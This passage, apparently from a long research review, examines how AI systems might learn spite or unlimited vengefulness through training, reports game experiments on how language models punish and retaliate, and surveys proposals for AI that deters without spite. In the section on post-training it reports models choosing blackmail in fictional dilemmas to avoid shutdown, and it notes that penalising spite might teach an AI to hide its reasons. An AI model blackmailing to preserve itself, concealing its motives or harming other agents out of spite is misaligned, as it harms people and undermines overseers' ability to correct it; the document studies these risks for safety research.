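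The case for keeping retribution because of its effects doesn't assume that anyone deserves punishment. Wiegman distinguishes a standard of rightness, which states what makes a punishment right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding when to punish. His argument counts only against the retributive standard. A rule that jailers always carry out sentences might deter crime and prevent favouritism, so a consequentialist could support it. But breaking the rule once in secret would weaken neither effect, so a jailer who values it only for its effects seems to have no reason to follow it in that case.

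Because of this problem, Freiman (2015) argues in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* that people may have to believe in retribution, not merely consider it useful. Suppose a passenger leaves a taxi without paying a $20 fare. Pursuing him will probably cost the driver more than $20 in lost work, and one driver's decision won't change what passengers generally expect. Even a driver who cares only about the public good would do better to work longer and give the extra money to charity. But if every driver reasons this way, passengers learn that they can ride for free, and everyone is worse off.

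A driver who follows a rule of always pursuing cheats only because it is useful can see that it isn't useful in this case, so the rule doesn't solve the problem for him. He has to think that pursuing the cheat is really right. Freiman grants, for the sake of argument, that such intuitions don't track the moral truth. Good effects could therefore depend on a belief that people have no good reason to hold. Mackie thought that most people are unhappy about punishing an offender for the benefit of others unless they can add that the offender deserves it, which supports this point.

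How much depends on the belief in deserved punishment is an empirical question. Taxi firms can take payment in advance, and governments can pay officials to pursue offenders whether or not the officials are angry. The belief also does harm where punishment achieves nothing. A jailer who sincerely held it could move the dying man to the cold cell, and a consequentialist who wanted jailers to hold it would have to weigh that night's suffering against the crimes the belief prevents elsewhere.

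## How an AI could learn the wish for revenge without its limits

An AI system might acquire a wish for revenge in training, though it has no ancestors to inherit one from. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. Some systems also learn by playing or bargaining against other agents. At every stage, training strengthens whatever inner tendencies lead to behaviour that scores well, and these may not be the tendencies the developers wanted.

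*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) describes how this could produce spite. It defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Vengefulness is spite towards agents that seem to have done wrong. An agent that punishes only to prevent future wrongs is not spiteful on this definition.

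Spite makes conflict more attractive. Suppose two AI agents can split a resource worth 10 evenly, or one can attack, which leaves the attacker with 4 and the other with nothing. An agent that cares only about its own share settles for 5. A spiteful agent also values each unit the other loses as much as a quarter of a unit for itself. Attacking deprives the other of 5, so it is worth 4 + 5/4 = 5.25 to the spiteful agent, which therefore attacks. A vengeful agent would do the same, but only if it believed that the other had wronged it.

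### Four routes to spite

Spite could arise in an AI as a commitment device, because it makes threats believable, just as thieves avoid a herdsman they know to be vengeful. If agents train against one another, an agent that is willing to take heavy losses in a fight may get better terms from the others, and training then reinforces whatever makes it fight. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, creates this pressure because the more likely one driver is to keep going, the less the other gains by doing so. As with people, spite gives an agent this advantage only if others can tell that it is spiteful.

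Spite can also earn reward even if nobody reacts to it. Suppose developers train two agents on a task and keep whichever scores higher. One would score 9 and its rival 10. If the first gives up 2 points to make the rival lose 4, it wins by 7 to 6, and the developers keep an agent that harms its rivals. If they had rewarded each agent for its own score, the attack would only have reduced its reward by 2 points. Training agents to outscore each other seems more likely to produce general hostility than vengefulness, since the rival has done nothing wrong.

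Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue similarly that competitive training could favour traits such as vengefulness and aggression, as evolution plausibly did in people. They say that researchers have hardly begun to test whether agents rewarded for beating others become more prone to conflict. They cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2023), in which repeated play and self-criticism made language models bargain more aggressively in a simple negotiation game. This is not evidence of spite, because a purely selfish agent would also bargain hard.

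An AI could also pick up spite from people. If it learns to copy someone who often retaliates when she gains nothing by it, wanting to retaliate is a simple way to match her behaviour. Hammond and colleagues include vengefulness among the human tendencies that models might learn from text or feedback. They accept that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish cheats, but consider vengefulness crude compared with carefully calibrated punishment.

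The remaining route is faulty generalisation, in which a tendency works well in the situations training covered but badly in others. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggest that human vengefulness may be an example. It probably evolved as a deterrent, yet people sometimes take wildly disproportionate revenge, and some religions teach that sinners suffer eternal torment.

Part of the evidence they give for this is weak. They quote a 2019 review in which Jackson, Choi and Gelfand conclude that people seldom take revenge with deterrence in mind. But we should expect this if a retributive motive evolved because it deterred. Only revenge that fails to deter, or that harms the avenger more than the deterrence is worth, suggests that the motive has generalised badly. The researchers who quote the review accept that vengefulness may have evolved partly for other reasons.

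They also describe how AI training could leave harsh punishment unchecked. An agent with a grim-trigger strategy cooperates until its partner cheats once, then punishes the partner forever. Suppose two trading agents each earn 3 per round when they cooperate and nothing in a round of punishment. One punishes cheating for two rounds, and the other uses grim trigger. If these threats keep every partner from cheating during training, both agents earn 3 in every round, and the milder one has no advantage. After release, each agent's partner breaks an agreement by mistake with 90 rounds left. The milder agent forgoes 6 by punishing, and the grim one forgoes 270.

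Natural selection would have acted against endless punishment in people, because our ancestors often harmed one another by accident or misjudgement, and anyone who never stopped punishing would soon have run out of partners. AI training can include mistakes too, especially early on, when agents that try actions at random make many of them. The argument that an AI could learn revenge without limits therefore applies best to training that continues long after all the agents have stopped cheating.

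The researchers argue that training could favour spite through grim punishment and the other routes, and they support this with economic models and comparisons with people. They don't claim to have found a spiteful AI, and they say they still need good tests for telling spite from justified punishment.

### Reasons, motives and cues

Imitation requires the most ordinary training of the four routes, because nearly every language model learns from what people write and how they judge. A model could learn the reasons people give for punishing, the motive their choices reveal, and the cues that determine when they act on that motive.

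People often say that punishment should deter, but then choose sentences according to what the offender deserves. A model trained on both their arguments and their judgments may therefore learn to justify punishment as a deterrent but set it by what the offender deserves. Political speeches and newspaper columns often claim that tough sentences keep the public safe. But if developers ask people how severely to punish an offender, the answers will mostly follow the seriousness of the wrong. A model can also learn retribution from text, which includes novels and angry posts by people who plainly want someone to suffer.

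*Alignment Revisited* (2025) predicts that the principles language models state will differ from the choices they make, because the models learn from text that reflects human inconsistencies. A model might then say that punishment exists to prevent crime, but punish to give offenders what they deserve. In that case, asking the model for its reasons would reveal little about its motive.

People can favour punishment even where they see little use in it. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm that an AI program, a robot or a human had caused in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Yet on average they doubted that punishing a machine would deter it (−0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2) or achieve retribution (−0.89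 on the same scale). They did think that machines could learn from their wrongs, but people who thought so were no keener to punish them.

If developers trained an AI on such answers, it would learn to favour punishment in cases where the people who gave the answers expected no deterrence. Whether it would also learn a retributive motive is less clear, because those people didn't expect retribution either. Some of them may have thought that punishing a robot meant switching it off.

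The cues may be harder to learn than the motive. Suppose Anna, the herder whose anger depends on such cues, suffers ten injuries and takes revenge for three of them. Her neighbours tell stories about those three for years, but nobody records the seven times she grumbled and let the matter drop. In the stories, revenge follows every injury, and nothing shows what set those three apart. A model that learns only from these stories about Anna could end up behaving like Boris, who always wants revenge.

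Ratings leave out cues for a different reason. Someone who judges a fictional offender on a screen doesn't need his help at harvest, can't get hurt punishing him, and has no reason to fear retaliation from his brothers. Her answers may accurately reflect what she thinks he deserves, but they can't show how these considerations would have held her back.

Some limits on human revenge are physical. People get tired, can attack only a few enemies at a time, and eventually die. A software agent that can cancel orders or file complaints loses very little each time it retaliates this way, and may be able to target thousands of others at once. Even if it learned perfectly that people hold back when revenge is dangerous, that would not restrain it when revenge was safe for it.

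Recent experiments suggest that a model can acquire a general attitude from examples of how someone reacts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten language models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned from reactions that reflected one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, though the reactions seldom named the belief. They then gave the models a questionnaire that also covered matters outside the training, such as how they explained events and what they remembered. On those questions, the models chose the answer that matched their trained belief 31 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent before training.

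The effect extended to unrelated tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable answered "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on factual questions they had previously got right. At least three quarters of the shift on the questionnaire remained when the training text presented the reactions as another person's thoughts. This matters for an AI that learns by imitating human writing, because much of that writing reports what other people thought and felt.

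By analogy, a model trained on the reactions of people who have just been wronged might learn to treat wrongdoers as if they deserve to suffer, even in situations those people never mentioned. But Wu and colleagues studied beliefs about the self, not revenge. They also found that mixing in reactions from a second belief weakened the effect, and ordinary human text mixes many attitudes. Their results are therefore more relevant to training a model to play one angry character than to training on text in general.

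### Two reward functions that usually agree

A reward function scores each possible action, and a learning agent looks for actions that score highly. If an agent tries to infer a reward function from records of how people punish, the candidates include a retributive one, which rewards harming wrongdoers in proportion to the wrong, and a deterrent one, which rewards harming them when it prevents more harm.

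Let w be the harm that a wrong does and h the harm that the punishment does. Assume that the wrongdoer gains as much as his victim loses, that victims catch every wrongdoer, and that a punishment deters if h is at least w. The proportionate function always sets h = w. Under the preventive function, a punishment smaller than w is useless because it deters nobody, and a larger one adds harm without preventing any more. A punishment of w that would stop n further wrongs prevents nw of harm and does w, so it is worthwhile if n is greater than 1. The two functions therefore give the same punishment whenever it would stop at least two more wrongs.

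Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, outline a similar case for proportionate punishment without the algebra. A lenient punishment may not deter, while a harsh one may do more harm than is needed to improve behaviour.

Suppose the agent has records of 1,000 wrongs. In 950 of them, punishment would have prevented at least two more wrongs, and people punished proportionately. These cases fit both functions equally well. In the other 50, punishment would have prevented nothing, so only those 50 show which function people were following. If whoever collected the records left them out, the agent couldn't learn which function it was, however long it studied the other 950.

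Including the 50 cases might not favour the preventive function either, because the result depends on what people were asked to decide. Most people in Baron and Ritov's study set the same penalty whether or not it would do any good, so an agent that learned from those penalties would rightly conclude that the proportionate function fits better. But the Danish students who chose between punishment and rehabilitation paid close attention to whether the offender would reoffend. An agent that learned from their choices would have evidence that this cue matters, which severity ratings mostly hide.

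When training data are ambiguous, an agent may learn a goal that fits the data and then competently pursue it in situations where the goal is wrong, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that training may have this result whenever it does not distinguish between two goals.

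*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two kinds of levels in simple games. In the first, one action serves both the intended goal and a stand-in goal, and nearly all the agents did well. In the second, the two goals require different actions, and the agents that failed at the intended goal were still capable enough to pursue the stand-in.

The goal an agent learns seems to depend partly on what it notices most easily. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of objects they hadn't trained on. Their preferences were fairly consistent and usually depended more on shape than on colour. An agent trained on red crosses thus tended to prefer other crosses to other red things, although its training had never required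 it to choose between shape and colour.

Accounts of human punishment usually emphasize the wrong and often leave out how many future wrongs the punishment will prevent. A learner might therefore be more likely to adopt a function that punishes in proportion to the wrong than one that punishes to prevent future wrongs. This is speculation from a simple experiment with an agent in a maze, and a language model may learn differently because it can work out consequences that such an agent cannot.

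Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a factory, and a supplier's agent lies about a delivery, which costs the factory $1,000. The buying agent can cancel an order, which would cost the supplier $1,000 and gain the factory nothing. No other supplier will hear of the cancellation. If the supplier's agent would otherwise tell several more lies like this one, either function would lead the buying agent to cancel. The table changes one detail of this case at a time to show where the two functions would lead the agent to act differently.

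| Situation | In proportion to the wrong | When it prevents more harm |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is closing down tomorrow | Cancel the order | Do nothing |
| The supplier has replaced its agent with an honest one | Cancel, if the wrong still counts against the supplier | Do nothing |
| The cancellation will look like a routine fault, so the supplier will never know it was a punishment | Cancel the order | Do nothing |
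| Buyers catch only 1 lie in 20, and a sufficient penalty would stop 100 more | Impose a loss of $1,000 | Impose a loss of $20,000 |

The last row shows that the preventive function isn't always gentler. It can produce a penalty twenty times the proportionate one, so an agent that follows it may need a separate limit based on what the offender deserves.

People meet similar cases, as the son did at the bedside, but an AI agent could meet them routinely. A company can delete or replace an opposing agent overnight, and the new one may use the same account. An agent that had learned to recognise wrongdoers by account name would then punish a replacement that had done nothing.

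### Restraint in the text and training after it

Text records restraint as well as revenge, in scriptures that praise mercy, histories of peace settlements, and novels in which the avenger relents. To predict what a character will do next, a model has to learn that people forgive more readily after an apology and forgive friends sooner than strangers. It may learn more about these cues than any single person does.

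It is less certain that this knowledge would govern the model's own actions. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. A model could likewise predict forgiveness without being forgiving, but it could also predict revenge without wanting it, which weakens the imitation argument.

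*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models navigating simple grids described in text often represented the relevant facts and the value of each action more reliably than they acted on them. If the same is true of punishment, a model could recognise that an offender is sorry and still treat him as if he weren't. *Outraged AI* (2025) found some sign of such a gap, since the models it tested gave more weight to emotion and less to cost than people did when deciding whether to punish.

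Some writers doubt that an AI could have a wish for revenge in the full sense. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that current systems have acquired preferences but not inherent values, because natural selection never gave them a drive to survive. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting that AI can absorb the moral regularities that evolution left in human data, and that these might form a digital counterpart to the human moral sense. If so, AI would presumably absorb retribution too. A buying agent with an acquired preference for harming liars would cancel the order whether or not that preference counts as a value.

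Developers can also change a model's dispositions after it has learned from human text. The best evidence is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional dilemmas, for example to avoid a shutdown. The paper concludes that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models reverted to what they had learned from text, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI. As one sign of this, a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

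Further training helped, but how much depended on its content. When the researchers trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, together with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The benefits of such document training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

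None of these dilemmas tested vengefulness, but the results show that a disposition a model has picked up from text need not be permanent. They also suggest that examples of restraint may not be enough if the model can't tell the reason for it. An AI that has seen people spare harmless enemies may do better if it also learns that they did so because punishment would have achieved nothing.

The order of training may matter too. In Brown and Young's mazes, an agent kept a preference it had learned in the first stage even after a second stage trained it to pursue something else. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. Similarly, a model that first learned to punish in proportion to the wrong might learn little from later training in which the punishment needed for prevention was usually the same. The researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk consider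 it an open question how much an AI's early motives shape its final goals, and say their case for trying to reduce spite depends partly on the answer.

### Is training like evolution?

Much of this relies on a comparison between training and natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that both blindly adjust the insides of a creature or system until it behaves in the required way, so what it ends up wanting may differ from what the process rewarded. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient…* illustrates their argument with contraception, which people use even though evolution selected them for reproduction. If the deterrence hypothesis is right, the wish for revenge is another example.

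Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains little information compared with a brain and nothing of what an individual learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, directly adjusts every parameter that determines the system's behaviour. They think it resembles learning within a lifetime more closely than evolution. If a culture regards lending at interest as immoral, for instance, we can reliably predict that a child who grows up there will think so too. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* also prefers the comparison with human learning, but adds that experiments on actual models are better evidence than any analogy.

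*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, compares AI development with dog breeding. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition between companies and armies already subjects AI to natural selection and will make it selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, much as they decide which dogs may breed, and they mostly select against aggression. In an essay with the same title, Boudry (2025) acknowledges that dogs still sometimes bite and that people have bred some to fight. He also agrees with Hendrycks that AI could become dangerous if people let systems compete for survival without human control.

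These objections affect the four routes differently. The breeding comparison weakens the idea that competition will produce spite, unless developers train or select agents for beating one another. It is a weaker objection to the imitation route, because a breeder can select only against behaviour he notices, and a retributive agent behaves well whenever desert and deterrence justify the same response.

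The comparison with upbringing makes imitation more plausible. If a model learns as a child learns from its culture, it may absorb the retributive motive from reading about punishment, just as a boy in a feuding village learns that he must avenge his father. But the boy's capacity for anger also evolved, and his anger may weaken when his enemy is plainly sorry or could be useful to him, whatever the village has taught him. The model would have to learn those limits from what the villagers say and do, or from its developers.

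## How language models punish, and proposals for AI that deters without vengefulness

Researchers have tested language models on many of the games that psychologists use to study revenge in people. The results show whether a model punishes, whom it punishes, and whether it holds back where people do, but it is much harder to tell from them what the model wants, if it wants anything.

### Outrage with little restraint

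*Outraged AI* compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people in a game about punishing on someone else's behalf. The agents were copies of GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, each given the age, gender and personality scores of one of the people. In each round, one player split 30 points with another, who had to accept. An observer with 10 points could then give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to take everything from the player who had made the split. Each observer saw 60 rounds, one for each combination of these ten amounts with six splits, from 15:15 to 20:10. The players were new in every round, so an observer could not gain by changing how they behaved later.

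People punished more as the splits became less equal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models mostly accepted equal splits, but they punished a 16:14 split about as often as a 20:10 split. The price affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher. Overall, the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

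A player who keeps 16 points has taken only one more than half, so a punishment that takes away all 16 is far out of proportion to the wrong. It also makes the players less equal, widening the gap between them from 2 points to 14. People had the same all-or-nothing choice and were more willing than the models to leave a small unfairness unpunished. In this respect the models resemble Boris, the herder who wants revenge for every injury.

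The price may have restrained people because they were playing for money, although each point was worth only a hundredth of a yuan. The models had nothing to lose, so a model that ignored the price wasn't acting against its own interests, but it failed to copy how people respond to a price.

Before and after each decision, the participants rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. The more unpleasant they reported feeling after an unfair split, the more they punished. After the researchers controlled for the price of punishing, this correlation was 0.73 for o3-mini, 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 0.19 for people and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. People and all the models except GPT-3.5 reported feeling better after punishing than after accepting the split, and the improvement was larger for these models than for people. Writers often describe revenge as satisfying,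 and people tend to overestimate how good it will feel, so a model trained on their writing might well exaggerate the satisfaction too.

In a second study, the researchers left out the questions about feelings for some of the decisions. Asking about feelings roughly doubled the odds that people would punish. It had a similar effect on o3-mini and a larger one on the other three models. To check whether answering any question on the same kind of grid would have this effect, the researchers gave some people a maths problem instead. Those people punished less than the ones who reported feelings. The researchers report this comparison only for people.

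The researchers conclude that an emotion-like state guides the models' choices, and that the models did not merely inherit the pattern from their training text. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a language model's report of its feelings becomes part of the input to its decision. If the model has learned from human writing that people who call themselves outraged go on to punish, reporting outrage will make it more likely to punish, whether or not it has any state resembling anger.

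*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment that steered models towards anger before they judged legal cases. When the models reasoned before answering, one of the two steering methods tended to make them assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment, as anger does in people. When they answered without reasoning, the effect weakened, disappeared or reversed in some models.

*Outraged AI* also found that people's feelings influenced their choices less when punishing was expensive, whereas the feelings that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reported influenced theirs more. Expense therefore seems to limit emotion's influence in people but not in these models. But the models punished so often that their choices may have varied very little when punishing was cheap, leaving little for emotion to explain, and this could partly account for the contrast with people.

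The study therefore supports the idea that a model can copy the connection between outrage and punishment more fully than it copies people's restraint. It can't establish that any of the models wanted the unfair player to suffer. The data are from mid-2025, and developers have released many newer models since then. The two tested models that reason before answering were already more sensitive to the price of punishing than the other two.

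### Victims, bystanders and generous players

Reasoning also reduced punishment in some of the experiments in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025). They compared pairs of models in 100 trials of several games. Both models in a pair came from the same developer, but only one reasoned at length before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model paid to punish a player who had not cooperated.

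| Model | When the model was the victim | When someone else was the victim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less, both as victims and as bystanders. DeepSeek's punished less as a victim but slightly more as a bystander, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern when it reasoned. Where the models punished less, the reason may be selfishness rather than more thought about deterrence, since a more selfish model would keep its money instead of spending it to cooperate or to punish. The reasoning models also cooperated less. In one game, o1 cooperated in only 16 of 100 trials, while GPT-4o cooperated in 95.

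GPT-4o's results look unlike human revenge. The Zurich experiment found that being the victim strengthens people's urge to punish, but GPT-4o punished mainly on behalf of others. This would make sense if it had learned that defending a stranger is admirable and hitting back is petty, which is how people often talk about the two. A personal grudge would not explain this well. The Gemini and DeepSeek models don't show the same pattern, since they punished heavily both as victims and on behalf of others.

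Other models have punished players who did nothing wrong. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 in a public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains from each contribution but the contributor loses. After seeing the contributions, players can give up one token to deduct three from another player.

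Three of the six models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, gave more punishment to players who had contributed more. The 1.5 and 14 billion parameter models did so even in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Some people also punish generous players, often because those players punished them earlier. Retaliation does not explain the models' behavior, because across all six sizes, the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next.

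A small model that harmed generous strangers could simply have matched large contributions with large numbers in its answer. Such harm isn't vengefulness, and it may not be hostility either. The 32-billion-parameter model instead punished the players who gave least. Teo warns that the results changed direction with model size and shifted with the wording, and that the software counted unreadable answers as zero punishment.

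In human experiments that Teo cites, the threat of punishment raised contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens. With the models, contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with other open-weight models. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models he could compare, by as much as 53 percent of what players had available to give. The typical model bought punishment in 97 percent of runs, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on it.

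These models copied the practice of punishing without getting its usual benefit, perhaps partly because of how the punished agents behaved. Teo's models hardly adjusted their contributions in response to earlier rounds, and even well-aimed punishment would seem ineffective against agents that don't learn from it.

Bin Tareaf also found signs that models can reproduce a human pattern when the reason for it is gone. In the usual ultimatum game, a player who rejects an offer gets nothing, but people tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. He changed the rules so that rejecting any offer paid 40 points out of 100, which makes it sensible to reject any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models did so. Qwen3-32B started to reject offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were following the human pattern and not the new payments. A model could similarly copy revenge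 from people, including what triggers it, in situations where revenge no longer does any good.

The same models were sometimes very sensitive to details that should not matter. In another game, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points when the researcher reversed the order of the two options. A single set of choices is therefore weak evidence of a stable motive.

### Retaliation and forgiveness

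The prisoner's dilemma tests how a model treats someone who has let it down. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-round version played by GPT-4 and other models. In each round, each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other nothing.

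In a ten-round game, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. This looks like a grudge, but it also earned GPT-4 90 points over the last nine rounds, compared with the 72 it would have earned by forgiving its partner. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds. It became more forgiving when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

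Defecting in this game punishes the partner but also protects or enriches the defector, so it can't show whether a model is vengeful or selfish. Those motives can be distinguished in games where the punisher only loses money by punishing.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 always defected if they had cooperated and their partner had defected, while Llama 3.3 cooperated 13 times out of 50. The models differed more when both players had just defected. Claude always went back to cooperating, Gemini did so 21 times, and GPT-4o never did.

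A one-sentence instruction could change these strategies. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models switched to defecting almost every time, and when told to be a saint, four of them cooperated whatever the partner did. Some models also didn't adjust to how soon the game was likely to end, although retaliation can prevent less future harm in a shorter game. Claude, for example, followed the same strategy whether the chance of the game ending after each round was 1 percent or 50 percent.

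*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including the most recent in these experiments, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In games about cooperation, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent defected. For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 84 and 0.3 percent. Affonso calls the Claude model a strict reciprocator and the Gemini model a grudge-holder.

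The second label is too strong. A player that copies its partner's last move would never cooperate right after a defection, but it would forgive as soon as the partner cooperated again. A researcher looking for a grudge would have to check whether a model stays hostile after its partner returns to cooperating, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4. The difference between 4.5 and 0.3 percent is also small, and many of the newest models played only once in each combination of game and opponent.

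In the last of ten rounds, the opponent can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation had kept it cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth round.

Researchers have studied social cues less. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) found that GPT-4o agents punished less, though still often, when their next partner would not learn of the punishment. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines whether models that apologise or offer compensation go on to cooperate.

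In all these games, the model is told what the other player did. In ordinary work it would have to decide whether someone had acted badly, and it might be slower than people to think so. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that a model explaining why an employee had or had not reported colleagues almost never suggested a competitive motive. When an added sentence gave the employee a grudge against the colleagues, the model suggested one in 55 to 93 percent of its answers. A model that rarely suspects malice would have fewer occasions for revenge, even if it punished harshly once it was sure.

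### Punishing only to prevent harm

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk want AI systems to be able to punish, because an AI that never punished could not deter anyone. But they think it is fairly clear that developers should keep AIs from punishing out of a wish to harm the offender. They want an agent that punishes when doing so prevents enough harm and never counts the offender's suffering as a benefit in itself.

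These proposals focus on what the AI wants as well as how it behaves, because agents generally try to preserve their preferences. If developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended, its other habits may change, but a preference for harming others could last. Removing that preference early might therefore help even if the rest of the training goes wrong.

An agent can try to deter lies by deciding case by case whether to punish them, or by committing to a policy in advance. Suppose the agent that buys parts for a factory loses a little when it cancels an order to punish a lie. If it decides case by case, it has the same problem as any planner, because it won't punish a lie about the last order and suppliers can safely lie then. It could instead commit in advance to cancelling after every lie, including the last. If suppliers know about this policy and believe it, they don't lie, and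 the agent rarely has to cancel.

Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it sticks to the policy it would have chosen before it learned what happened. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk say this might in principle be the right way for an AI to punish, but may be hard to train. Updatelessness also makes vengefulness harder to recognise, because an updateless agent and a vengeful one would both cancel a supplier's last order over a lie, even though cancelling brings no future benefit.

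The two still differ in other cases. An updateless agent has no reason to punish a supplier that could not have known about the policy, since the policy could not have influenced that supplier. The agent also has no reason to punish more harshly than deterrence requires. If paying only after delivery would prevent lies equally well, the agent would have no reason to prefer punishment.

### Changing the examples and the rewards

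Among other remedies, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that developers could filter out training examples and feedback that favour pointless retaliation. Filtering alone might achieve little, because the remaining examples of retaliation would fit either vengefulness or deterrence as a motive. Developers could replace the deleted examples with ones in which someone holds back and explains why, since Anthropic's experiments on blackmail suggest that the reasons matter.

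Developers could also instruct the people who demonstrate how a model should treat other agents. If the instructions only asked for deterrence, the demonstrators might punish everyone more harshly, as the Princeton students did. They would probably need specific instructions, such as to check whether the offender can reoffend, ask who will hear of the punishment, and choose the mildest penalty that would deter.

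Other remedies change what training rewards. Selecting agents for their absolute performance, rather than for outscoring a rival, removes the incentive to give up points to make the rival lose more.

The researchers also suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others. This would not work if developers still compared rivals with each other. The agent that attacked its rival turned a defeat by 9 to 10 into a win by 7 to 6. If each agent's total also included half of the other's score, the first agent would lose by 14 to 14.5 without the attack. With the attack, both totals would fall, but the first agent would win by 10 to 9.5, so developers would have to use the two remedies together.

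Absolute scores can still reward a willingness to fight, because an agent scores higher if others fear it and give way. The researchers therefore also propose leaving out training environments where this happens, like the game of Chicken, and replacing purely competitive games with tasks that teach the same skills. Developers could also search for situations that provoke an AI into conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour there. Without a reliable way to identify spite, they will also penalise useful deterrence and perhaps teach the AI to hide its reasons.

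### Telling spite from warranted punishment

The researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk say they need to be clearer about what would count as strong evidence of spite before they can build such a test. They suggest automatically testing different explanations of an agent's behaviour and using alignment tools to question it about its reasons for punishing.

The experiments on people suggest how to test an agent's behaviour. A researcher could let the buying agent choose between cancelling an order, which would harm a dishonest supplier, and demanding proof of delivery, which would prevent further lies without harming anyone. If both are equally effective and cost the factory the same, an agent that cares only about prevention has no reason to prefer cancelling. The researcher could then make cancelling more expensive and see how much the agent will pay to harm the supplier. Like the men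 in Zurich, the agent could also face some cases in which the supplier would never learn of the punishment, and others in which a computer, not the supplier, had caused the factory's loss.

None of the language model experiments described here combines these controls. A good test would also need unfamiliar situations, since a model might reproduce a memorised answer to a well-known game. Even then, an updateless agent might punish secretly because it follows a general rule. The researcher would have to find out whether the agent had adopted that rule to prevent lies, and the agent's own explanation may not be enough to establish this.

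### Would an AI without vengefulness be exploited?

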